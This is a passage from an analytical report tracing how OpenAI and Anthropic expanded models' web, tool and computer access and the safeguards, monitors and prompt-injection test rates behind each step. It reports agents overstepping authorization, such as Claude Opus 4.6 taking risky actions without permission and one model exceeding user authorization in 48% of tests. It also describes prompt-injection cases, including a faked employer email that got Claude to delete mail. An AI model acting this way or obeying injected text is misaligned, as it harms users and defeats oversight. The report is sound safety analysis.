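OpenAI replaced the ban with several safeguards. Capacity Media's *OpenAI unveils Operator* reported that the agent would ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. OpenAI (2025) described two more safeguards in an addendum to the o3 model's system card, the developer's published account of a system's tests and safeguards. A "Watch Mode" required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and a separate monitor paused the agent if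 something on the screen looked suspicious.

WebGPT couldn't submit a form because its software had no command for doing so. Operator could submit almost anything, so preventing unwanted submissions depended largely on its training and the user's attention. In OpenAI's tests, the first version asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. A version based on o3, which replaced it in May 2025, did so in 94%, including every financial transaction in the test. Not counting the monitor, prompt injections worked 23% of the time on the first version and 20% on the second.

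OpenAI did not state in the addendum whether Operator used live websites or copies during training, so a reader can't tell whether the training crossed Hilton's bright line. The finished product did perform tasks with real-world side effects.

Deep research, launched in February 2025, mostly read the web rather than acting on it. It searched and read over many steps to write a report, and it could also read a user's files and run code. OpenAI explained in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it did not let the model construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones. WebGPT had a similar restriction, since it could only follow existing links, but the reason had changed. OpenAI now wanted to stop a hijacked model from sending a user's secrets to an attacker by putting them in a web address.

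OpenAI also trained deep research to resist prompt injection. Before these defenses, between 1.5% and 4.0% of attacks succeeded in text-only tests, depending on the attack type, and between 5.4% and 18.5% succeeded in tests that included images. Afterwards, eight of the ten success rates were zero, and the other two each reflected a single successful attack. The image tests were small, and zero successes in 37 attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test.

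The deep research card's section on training is relevant to the phrase "even at train time". The best version of WebGPT had learned by imitating people, and a second model picked the best of its answers. Deep research learned to browse through reinforcement learning, which Nakano and colleagues expected to reinforce a trick like the Wikipedia edit. In that section, OpenAI described the tasks and the grading, but did not explain whether the model practiced on the live web or what would have caught an exploit if the model had found one.

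In July 2025 OpenAI merged the two products into one agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined deep research's ability to investigate with Operator's browser, and added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. That gave one system all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. In this case OpenAI did consider the combination, writing that prompt injections could do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent "has access to more tools simultaneously".

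The merger weakened limits that had made sense for the separate products. The rule against constructing web addresses may have survived in part of the new agent, since OpenAI said it was listing only some of its defenses. But an attacker could now steal data without putting it in a web address, by getting the agent to type it into a form. In its May risk assessment, OpenAI mentioned that Operator had no terminal. Eight weeks later, Operator's successor had a terminal with restricted network access.

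OpenAI published the following results for attacks on the visual browser. Each figure is the share of attacks that a model resisted without monitors or other safeguards.

| Type of attack | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

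ChatGPT agent had more access than o3 Operator and was worse at protecting data. It also refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, less often (89% of the time, compared with 98% for o3 Operator). These results alone would not meet a rising burden of proof. OpenAI's case rested on additional safeguards, including monitors and filters, but the passage describing them gives no success rates. The agent asked for confirmation almost every time before purchases and other critical actions.

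OpenAI was more demanding about biological weapons than about web access. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of danger as a precaution, which put the burden of proof on the developer. For web access, it listed three limits that would apply "at launch". The user had to watch the agent on sensitive sites, the terminal could make only certain GET requests, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was off. After each limit, OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the decision. Readers of the system card could tell that the limits were provisional, but not what evidence would justify lifting them.

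### Inside the user's own browser

Operator and ChatGPT agent worked in a separate browser, where users had to log in to any account they wanted the agent to use. ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI released in October 2025, put the agent in the same browser people used to read their email and pay their bills. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that OpenAI did this so the agent could work on everyday tasks using "the same space, context, and data" as the user.

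In some respects Atlas had less access than ChatGPT agent. OpenAI announced that Atlas's agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. It would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching, and users could run it logged out of their accounts. According to launch material quoted by Willison, the agent also could not read or write ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI had called that limit provisional in July, and it was still in force when Atlas launched. In June 2026 the company's help page still listed the restrictions on code, downloads and other programs.

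OpenAI was open about the risks of its Atlas browser. At the launch, an employee spoke of "an entirely new set of risks", Axios reports in *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). A notice in the product told users that attackers might break through its safeguards, read their data, or act as them on sites where they were logged in. According to Fortune (2025), security researchers soon showed that a few words in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent. In December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with scams on the web.

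Anthropic had begun testing a similar product, an extension for the Chrome browser, in August 2025. It published attack rates at every stage, which makes its reasoning easier to check. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* begins by presenting work in the browser as "the next logical step" after connecting the company's model Claude to calendars and documents. Anthropic also thought browser-using AI was inevitable, and noted that other such agents were already appearing.

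The pilot was open to 1,000 subscribers. Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as making a purchase. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services. It then ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the extension in an optional "autonomous mode" in which Claude asked less often. In one attack, Claude followed instructions in an email faked to look like it came from the user's employer, and deleted old mail without checking. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

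Anthropic pointed out that the extension's 11.2% attack success rate was lower than the rate for its existing computer-use product, in which Claude could also see and control a screen. Willison (2025) called it "still a catastrophic failure rate". The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic's baseline is a product already on the market, while Willison's is a model that can't act in a browser at all.

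Before releasing the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to consider more kinds of attack and bring the rates "much closer to zero". In November 2025 it opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription plan and reported a new test, with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks each model encountered, 10.7% succeeded against an older model with the original safeguards and 1.4% against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a "meaningful risk".

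In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the extension's release to all paying customers and said that Claude no longer needed a person's approval for each action. Instead, a classifier, a program trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models, even without extra safeguards. It then wrote a harder test using attacks from professional testers. With all safeguards on, none of these attacks succeeded against three of the newest models, and 0.3% succeeded against a fourth, Claude Fable 5.

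This is real progress. If every attack has the same independent chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about six attempts at a rate of 11.2%, 50 at 1.4%, and 230 at 0.3%. But on the harder test, 16.7% of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 running with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had expanded access partly because of a rate of 1.4%. Differences in settings and grading may explain some of the gap, but an attack success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. Attackers will presumably improve on the 2026 set as well.

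The reason and evidence for ending routine approval were published, so that change is not creep in the sense used here. But Anthropic's 2026 announcement does not mention the blocked categories of website, so readers can't tell from it whether banks are still off limits.

### Labels for unsolved risks

By 2026 OpenAI had so many features with network access that it introduced a standard warning for some of them. *Elevated Risk labels* explains that certain features carry risks, especially from prompt injection, that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". The label applies, for example, to network access for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which lets it look up documentation on the web. The labeled features are optional, and OpenAI's usual promises about its services don't cover them. OpenAI may remove a label once it decides that safeguards have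 reduced the risk enough.

OpenAI's reason is that some users may accept these risks and should be able to choose. This reasoning has some merit. A programmer who works only with public code has little to lose from a prompt injection, and a ban would protect other people by depriving that programmer of a useful tool. Unlike a system card, the label also appears on the settings screen, where people make the decision.

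The label nevertheless reverses part of the 2021 condition, in which Nakano and colleagues expected the developer to prove that access was safe enough. Now the developer states that it has not fully solved the problem, and the user decides whether to go ahead. Users can accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of the colleagues whose messages are in their inbox. In the Wikipedia example, the victims would be readers who had never used the system.

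### What became of the 2021 condition

OpenAI cited WebGPT in its 2023 plugins announcement but did not repeat the paper's condition about the burden of proof. Neither the Operator addendum nor the page on Elevated Risk labels mentions it. Anthropic never adopted the condition, but its promise to bring attack rates much closer to zero is more specific and easier to hold the company to.

There is a good case that the two companies partly met the condition without quoting it. In 2021 the evidence was a short argument. By 2023 it included attacks by outside testers, and from 2025 it included measured rates, training against prompt injection, and monitors that could stop an agent. Anthropic also published results that made its earlier safeguards look bad. Some limits lasted, such as the Atlas agent's inability to run code or download files. These documents show that developers looked at the risks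 even as they gave systems more access.

Over the same period, most of the facts that had made the risk "very low" stopped being true. WebGPT could not submit forms, did not use anyone's accounts, and was too weak to get around its restrictions. By August 2026, Claude could fill in forms using a person's existing logins, with a classifier approving its actions. Developers replaced limits that did not depend on the model's behavior with safeguards that work most of the time. The newer safeguards are much better than those of January 2025, but they protect against a danger that WebGPT's software mostly ruled out.

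The choice of comparison helps explain how this could happen while the published numbers improved. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with two versions of Operator, and Anthropic compared its extension with its computer-use product and later with earlier versions of the extension. A text-only model has no score on such tests because it never opens a web page. Its rate of leaking files through a malicious page is zero, so any comparison with it would show an increase. That increase may well be worth accepting for a useful product, but the published comparisons don't address whether it is, because each starts from a system that already had some of the access.

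Web access also makes it harder to meet a burden of proof that rises with capability, because it makes capability harder to measure. OpenAI notes in the system card for ChatGPT agent that a model that can browse may find test answers online, so a high score may not reflect its own ability.

The evidence for the two signs of creep described at the start is mixed. OpenAI did assess the combined tools in ChatGPT agent, which counts against the idea that nobody looked at more than one step at a time. But OpenAI also dropped the burden-of-proof condition without giving a reason in the documents where one would expect to find it, which looks more like creep. The condition was, however, too vague for anyone to say when a system stopped meeting it. A numerical threshold, such as "no access to forms until fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds", would have made it possible to tell by January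 2025.

Public documents can't show what happened inside the companies. OpenAI mentions "governance reviews" before the launch of deep research and describes a Safety Advisory Group that determines risk levels, but a system card reports their conclusions without the arguments behind them. Someone may have compared ChatGPT agent with a text-only model in an internal memo, or reread the WebGPT paper before approving Operator. One participant in the LessWrong debate recalled informal discussions of the WebGPT project's risks and believed that stronger arguments against it would probably have stopped it.

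The published record also overrepresents approvals, because companies write launch announcements and system cards for products they release. If OpenAI or Anthropic ever refused a request for wider web access because the evidence was too weak, there would probably be no public record of it.

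## Documents on tools: from function calls to control of a computer

Over the same years, developers gave language models tools that had little to do with the web. The first were as harmless as a calculator, but by 2026 a model could operate almost any program on a person's computer. The questions are the same as for web access: what developers allowed, why, within what limits, and what happened to those limits.

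### Five harmless tools

In February 2023, researchers at Meta published *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a method for teaching a model when to use a tool without requiring anyone to label which calls were useful. The model read ordinary text and guessed where a tool call might help. In a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, for example, it might insert a request to divide 400 by 1,400, and software would run the request and return 0.29. The team then measured how well the model predicted the words that came next. They kept a call only if seeing its result reduced the prediction error by a set amount, compared with making no call or seeing the call without its result. Finally, they trained the model on the text with the remaining calls inserted.

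Their reason was that language models are bad at arithmetic, dates and recent facts, which much simpler programs handle well. The five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system, and none of them could change anything in the outside world. With the calculator, a fairly small model solved 40.4% of the problems in one set of math questions, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%.

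The model could make only one call per input, which kept it from calling tools endlessly. It also couldn't pass one tool's output to another or refine a poor search. These limits would have restrained a model with more dangerous tools, but the team had not chosen them for safety. Schick and colleagues listed the lack of chaining and of interactive use as shortcomings, and called better interaction with the search engine "an exciting direction for future work". Later developers therefore had good reason to remove such limits, and no one had stated a reason to keep them.

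The team also tested three of the tools with smaller models. The tools made little difference to the smallest models and began to help at around 775 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. This is a small, measured example of how upgrading a model can make the access it already has more useful.

### Code, plugins and functions

OpenAI's plugin announcement of March 2023 introduced a code interpreter alongside ChatGPT's read-only browser. ChatGPT could now run the programs it wrote, for example to analyze a spreadsheet or convert a file. OpenAI compared this to having "a very eager junior programmer". The code ran in a sandbox with limited resources and no internet connection. OpenAI conceded that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful, but believed it was "the right initial tradeoff". By July 2025, ChatGPT agent had a terminal with restricted network access.

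OpenAI relied on plugins from other companies for actions in the outside world, and described them as a "safety-first" way of making the connection. It chose the first partners itself, and users picked which plugins to switch on. Even so, approving a single partner gave access to thousands of programs. The plugin from Zapier, a company that links software products, offered more than 50,000 actions across more than 5,000 apps, according to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023).

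OpenAI said it added plugins partly because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT appeared and many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Demand for third-party plugins proved weaker than this suggested. In June 2023 Willison was using the browser and code interpreter every day, but he had not made a habit of using any third-party plugin.

That same month, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a more general version of the same mechanism, with models trained to write calls to functions that developers described themselves. Any customer could now connect a model to any function they could write, including one that sent email or queried a database.

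OpenAI acknowledged that this raised unsolved problems and cited a demonstration in which text returned by a tool had redirected the model. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask for the user's confirmation before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase, but the announcement did not make either precaution a condition of access. Three months earlier OpenAI had chosen its partners, whereas it was now advising developers it had not selected.

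The LessWrong post *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* criticized the rollout as sudden. It conceded that GPT-4 could already call functions to some extent without special training, and that people had used it to build agents that pursued all sorts of goals. But those agents often failed, for instance by inventing tools they didn't have, and the new training made agents much more viable. This is a fair objection to the argument that developers were already building agents anyway, because unreliability had limited harmful uses along with useful ones.

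### Images as a stepping stone

OpenAI had an unusually good reason to make image input widely available in September 2023. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the company's work with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with impaired vision. By September, some 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day. OpenAI also set limits suited to a system that processes photographs. For example, it trained the model to refuse to identify people and reported that the model did so more than 98% of the time.

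According to a footnote in the system card, OpenAI did not closely examine some further dangers of the version of GPT-4 with vision, including weapons development, self-replication and "system interaction". It relied on its assessments of the text version, because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". This local justification was probably right in 2023, since being able to describe a button in a photograph did not enable the model to press it.

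In the same card, OpenAI tested whether the model could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and warned that this skill could let AI systems use "systems intended for human use". It also found that attackers could put forbidden instructions in a screenshot, where filters that search text would miss them. Both concerns became much more important once a model could act on what it saw.

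OpenAI used nearly the same reasoning for sound in August 2024, when its *GPT-4o System Card* reported that the model's voice feature "doesn't meaningfully increase" the severe risks covered by the company's safety framework. The finding was supported by evaluations and a review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, not just a footnote, but it still covered only what one modality added.

Anthropic's models gained image input with Claude 3 in March 2024. Seven months later, *Developing a computer use model* said that the company's earlier work on tool use and images had "provided the groundwork" for a model that controls a computer. Claude could already interpret images and write requests for software to carry out. Someone who assessed image input by asking what harm a picture could do would not have considered a model that looks at a screen and moves the mouse.

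### How Claude uses a computer

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on October 22, 2024. The developer's software takes a screenshot and sends it to Claude along with the user's request. Claude finds the button or box it needs and counts how many pixels it lies from the edges of the image. It then writes a command, such as to click at that position or type some text. The software carries out the command and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is done. Anthropic found that accurate pixel counting was critical, because a model that miscounts clicks in the wrong place.

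Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and gave it no internet access during training "for safety reasons". In 2021, the WebGPT researchers had called for this kind of caution during training. Claude generalized to other software faster than Anthropic's researchers expected. Blocking internet access presumably kept training mistakes from affecting anyone outside, but using only a few programs did little to limit what software the finished model could operate.

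Many of the product's early limits were unintended. Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and because it saw the screen as a series of still pictures, it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, while the next-best similar system scored less than 8% and people usually score 70% to 75%. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) adds that Claude's score rose to 22.0% when it had more steps per task.

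Anthropic also set some limits. It encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks, and built classifiers to detect computer use and check whether it was causing harm. With a US election two weeks away, it steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It warned that text on the screen could contain a prompt injection.

Anthropic wrote that developers had previously "made tools fit the model", whereas now the model could fit the tools. With function calling, a reviewer could ask for the list of functions, but a model with a screen and a mouse can use every program on the computer, including programs installed later. The housing institute's team had to request access to email and web forms separately, but a single request for computer use would have covered both.

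### The case for starting early

One of Anthropic's two arguments for releasing the feature was that computer use mainly makes the model's existing skills easier to apply, without greatly increasing them. The company therefore expected ordinary harms such as spam and fraud. It checked this against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns models to numbered AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous their capabilities are. The new Claude stayed at Level 2.

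In this report's terms, Anthropic was saying that computer use is an affordance, not a capability. That is largely correct but not very reassuring. An attacker who hijacks an agent with a prompt injection needs the agent's access more than its intelligence, and a system that sorts models by capability may barely reflect a large change in what they can access. Making it easier for a model to apply its skills also matters more when the model is more skilled, as Anthropic recognized when it wrote that computer use might exacerbate the risks of future models.

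Anthropic also judged that, because later models would be more dangerous, it was "likely better to introduce computer use now", while models still needed only Level 2 safeguards. It could then start on the safety problems before the stakes were too high, rather than add the feature for the first time to a model with much more serious risks.

The comparison assumes that someone will add computer use sooner or later, which was a reasonable guess. It leaves out the option of building the feature early and testing it privately. If the argument is right, early release should teach the developer something useful, and those lessons should make the feature safer by the time stronger models have it. Later events can check both predictions.

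The first prediction turned out to be largely right. In February 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) described a method that Anthropic had developed for the launch. One click on a website may be a harmless software test, while thousands of similar clicks may be a scheme to defraud advertisers. A classifier that judges each interaction separately can't tell these apart. The method therefore has a model summarize every interaction, then summarize the summaries for each user, and flag suspicious patterns for a person to review.

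Human raters found 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for judging harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on its list of harms. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst misuse Sumers and colleagues had seen was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. They warned that new harms might emerge as the technology matured. That caution was sensible, because a model that fails most computer tasks is also little help to someone trying to misuse it.

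### When stronger models inherited the feature

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a good test of the second prediction because Anthropic deployed it with Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model was at times "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without asking the user's permission.

In pilot tests of deliberate misuse, Claude Opus 4.6 used an Excel spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas, and it kept a criminal gang's accounts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. It rarely or never did such things in ordinary text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard safety training was "likely less effective" when the model worked through a graphical interface. A separate report on sabotage risks found the same weakness in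 the previous model, Opus 4.5. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that both models had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways".

These results expose a gap in the argument about barriers. Anthropic had reasoned, correctly, that computer use would let Claude apply its existing skills in more places. But the training that made Claude refuse to use those skills for harm did not carry over as well as the skills themselves. The tests also confirmed Anthropic's warning that computer use might make a stronger model's risks worse. The company did not think any of the problems were serious enough to change its decision to deploy the model, and considered the overall risk of sabotage low but not negligible.

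Because Anthropic launched the feature early, it already had more than a year of practice in monitoring real use when the stronger models arrived. A company adding the feature for the first time in 2026 would have had none. However, Anthropic made the discovery about safety training through its own new tests, more than fifteen months after the launch. Those tests needed a model and a computer but no customers, so the company could perhaps have run them on the weak model of 2024. The evidence therefore supports building risky features early and testing them thoroughly. It supports early public release mainly where the lesson depends on real users, as it did for click fraud.

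Anthropic's 2024 premise that models needed only Level 2 safeguards no longer held for Opus 4.6. At the start of the system card, Anthropic explains its release decision under the headings of autonomy, weapons, cyberattacks and the difficulty of testing under time pressure. The company tests computer use at length elsewhere in the card, but this opening account has no heading for it and does not return to the argument for introducing the feature.

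The premise that Claude was bad at using computers also stopped being true. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results on a later version of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026, which is within the range Anthropic had given for people. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, and the best system, which could also run code, had scored 90.2%.

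XLANG Lab and its collaborators wrote a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), because the tasks in the old one were short. The new tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each and may involve email, banking and team chat. In June the best model fully completed 20.6% of them. Models have improved quickly since then, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 89.3% on part of an updated version. That score includes partial credit, so it can be high even when many tasks are unfinished. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, the slightly older Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit on a modified version of the test but fully completed 41.7% of the tasks.

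How agents fail may matter more for safety than how often they fail. In the June tests, they clicked and typed competently but forgot constraints the user had stated, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final checks. A user who writes "don't submit this until I've seen it" needs the agent to still remember that instruction an hour later.

### Standing access to files and accounts

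A month after launching computer use, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, the standard that lets users combine tools from many vendors. The problem, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, was that even the best models were "constrained by their isolation from data". Developers had to build a separate connection for every source, and a common standard would spare them that work.

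In the first version of the protocol, described by Willison (2024) in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the user set up Claude's desktop app to start small programs called servers, each of which gave the model a list of tools and data. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) noted that a model could use such connections to change data as well as read it.

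The announcement calls the connections "secure" but does not discuss risks or say what a server should not be allowed to do. It also says Claude was good at writing new servers quickly, so models were now making it easier to extend their own access. Anthropic has since previewed a Model Hardware Standard for agents that operate physical devices.

Anthropic's *Computer use* took the opposite view of isolation. Its 2025 edition, by which time the feature had passed to the Claude 4 models, still advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data. A careful developer could follow both documents by connecting only harmless data. But limiting what Claude can reach makes the other team's product less useful, even as it makes computer use safer.

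In March 2026 Anthropic brought computer use to subscribers' own Macs, again as a preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) reports that users could assign a task from their phone and have Claude do it on their computer at home. Claude would first look for a suitable connection, such as one to Google Calendar, and would operate the program through the screen if there was none. Leaving a service unconnected was therefore no longer enough to ensure that Claude stayed out of it.

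The main limit was that Claude had to ask before using each new application, and the user could stop it at any time. Permission for an application is broader than permission for a single action, since a mail program can both show messages and send them. Anthropic also advised people to keep Claude away from sensitive data during the preview. In 2024 a developer could follow similar advice by giving Claude a separate virtual computer with nothing valuable on it, but this is harder to do on a personal Mac, where people keep their sensitive data.

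By then many people had given an agent this kind of access without waiting for a large company to offer it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became so popular that OpenAI hired the Austrian programmer who made it, according to Open Magazine's *Computer Control*. XLANG Lab groups it with two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, as agents that browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop programs. One installation thus provides most of the affordances in this chain. SiliconANGLE warned that attackers could hijack OpenClaw's connections to other software and take over whatever the agent could reach.

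OpenClaw doesn't fit the pattern of the earlier steps, because thousands of users decide separately to widen access, rather than one company. A reader can ask OpenAI why it lifted the ban on forms. Each user of an open-source agent makes the decision privately by installing it, usually with no security officer to consult and no earlier condition to remember. A company's limits are less effective when people can download a program that lacks them.

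Researchers also combine these kinds of access. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), tested on OSWorld 2.0, controls the screen through a Model Context Protocol server and runs shell commands on the same machine. When a task requires the user's authorization, a simulated user running on the same model as the agent replies. This is harmless in a test environment, but a good score there is little evidence of what happens when the person giving permission is tired or in a hurry.

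### Which reasons expire

Developers have repeatedly used the same few reasons to justify giving models access to tools and the web. The reason that most clearly stops applying as models improve is that the model is weak. This was true when it was used to support WebGPT's browser in 2021 and computer use in 2024, but Claude's OSWorld score rose from 14.9% to the human range in about seventeen months.

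The argument for starting early also stops applying at some point, and it doesn't support giving a Level 3 model access to someone's own Mac. By then the developer needs to show what it learned and why that is enough.

The claim that a step is small can remain true after the conclusion drawn from it no longer holds. Image input added little to GPT-4's ability to interact with other systems, and that comparison will always be true. But the conclusion that the old assessment still covered the new system stopped holding once a model with image input could also click. Developers make the same kind of comparison between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens its discussion of risk by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to save work if Fable 5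 was the right baseline, but any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over to the new one.

Demand doesn't expire as a justification, and each release tends to strengthen it. People who have used one agent ask for the next, and developers can point to them as evidence that the practice already exists. This argument has some merit, because if people will give an agent control of their computers anyway, a product that asks permission may well be safer than what they would otherwise install. But the number of people who do this doesn't show how dangerous it is.

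Developers can also keep comparing new safeguards with old ones indefinitely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether models go beyond what the user has authorized when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That is an excellent result for Astra, but it also means that OpenAI's customers had been using a model that, without those safeguards, overstepped in nearly half of these cases. Astra could have overstepped in a quarter of them and still easily shown an improvement.

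The reasons that expire are more useful to a reviewer because each depends on a fact that someone can check again later, such as a test score or a safety level. A developer could repeat the other reasons at every step without ever having to stop.

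## Experiments and usage data on how access is approved and used

A reviewer can recheck an outdated reason for access only after noticing that something has changed. Psychologists have tried to measure how well people notice slow change, but one of the two researchers who published a widely repeated result, from experiments with jars of pennies, no longer believes it. More useful evidence now comes from coding agents, because their developers can count what users approve and what they let through without review.

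### Pennies in a jar

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked people to act as watchdogs. In each round, a watchdog saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and, below it, an estimate of the amount. The watchdog could reject the estimate or sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. Signing paid 4% of the estimate, so inflated estimates paid more. A computer checked one time in ten, and anyone who had signed for an inaccurate estimate lost $5.

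For half of the 76 participants in the first study, the estimates stayed honest for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. People who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. Greed explains little of this, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents.

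Gino and Bazerman ran three more studies to look for the cause. In one, participants judged twelve estimates and then guessed the amounts in some jars themselves. The slow-rise group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23, so the slow rise may have shifted their idea of a normal amount. In another, the researchers removed the reward for approving, and the gap remained (31% against 16%). In the third, they paid participants $1 for each correct judgment. The slow-rise group still approved 19% of the inflated estimates, while the other group approved 3%.

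This looks like a small-scale example of the moving baseline, but it is not reliable evidence. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. According to the Atlantic article *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an internal Harvard report concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies wrongdoing.

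Experiments on people's own cheating have produced conflicting results on whether small misdeeds lead to larger ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues, who argue that they do, because people justify small misdeeds more easily. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four others in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came at once than when they had already committed minor forms of it. Neither set involved a person overseeing someone else, as a security officer does when reading a request for more access.

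This does not undermine the argument about moving baselines, which rests on how policies measure change and on Vaughan's NASA archive, not on people failing to perceive gradual change. But the stronger and more popular claim, that people reliably accept in small steps a change they would refuse if it came all at once, has lost its support.

### How users loosen their grip

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user for approval before each command or file change. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so this default meant a great many requests.

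Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used this arrangement in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

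Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of care. Beginners approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible and fits how people supervise a junior colleague, but the common reasons for interrupting don't look much like safety supervision. People stepped in to supply missing context or corrections (32%), because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they had what they needed (7%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the reasons listed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

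It is also unclear how much of the change is due to experience. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

A second set of data covers companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, so human involvement falls on the tasks where mistakes are harder to spot. Still, Claude, which classified the actions, judged only 0.8% of them irreversible.

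In the study, Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. For comparison, Anthropic cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but warned that the two figures measure different things.

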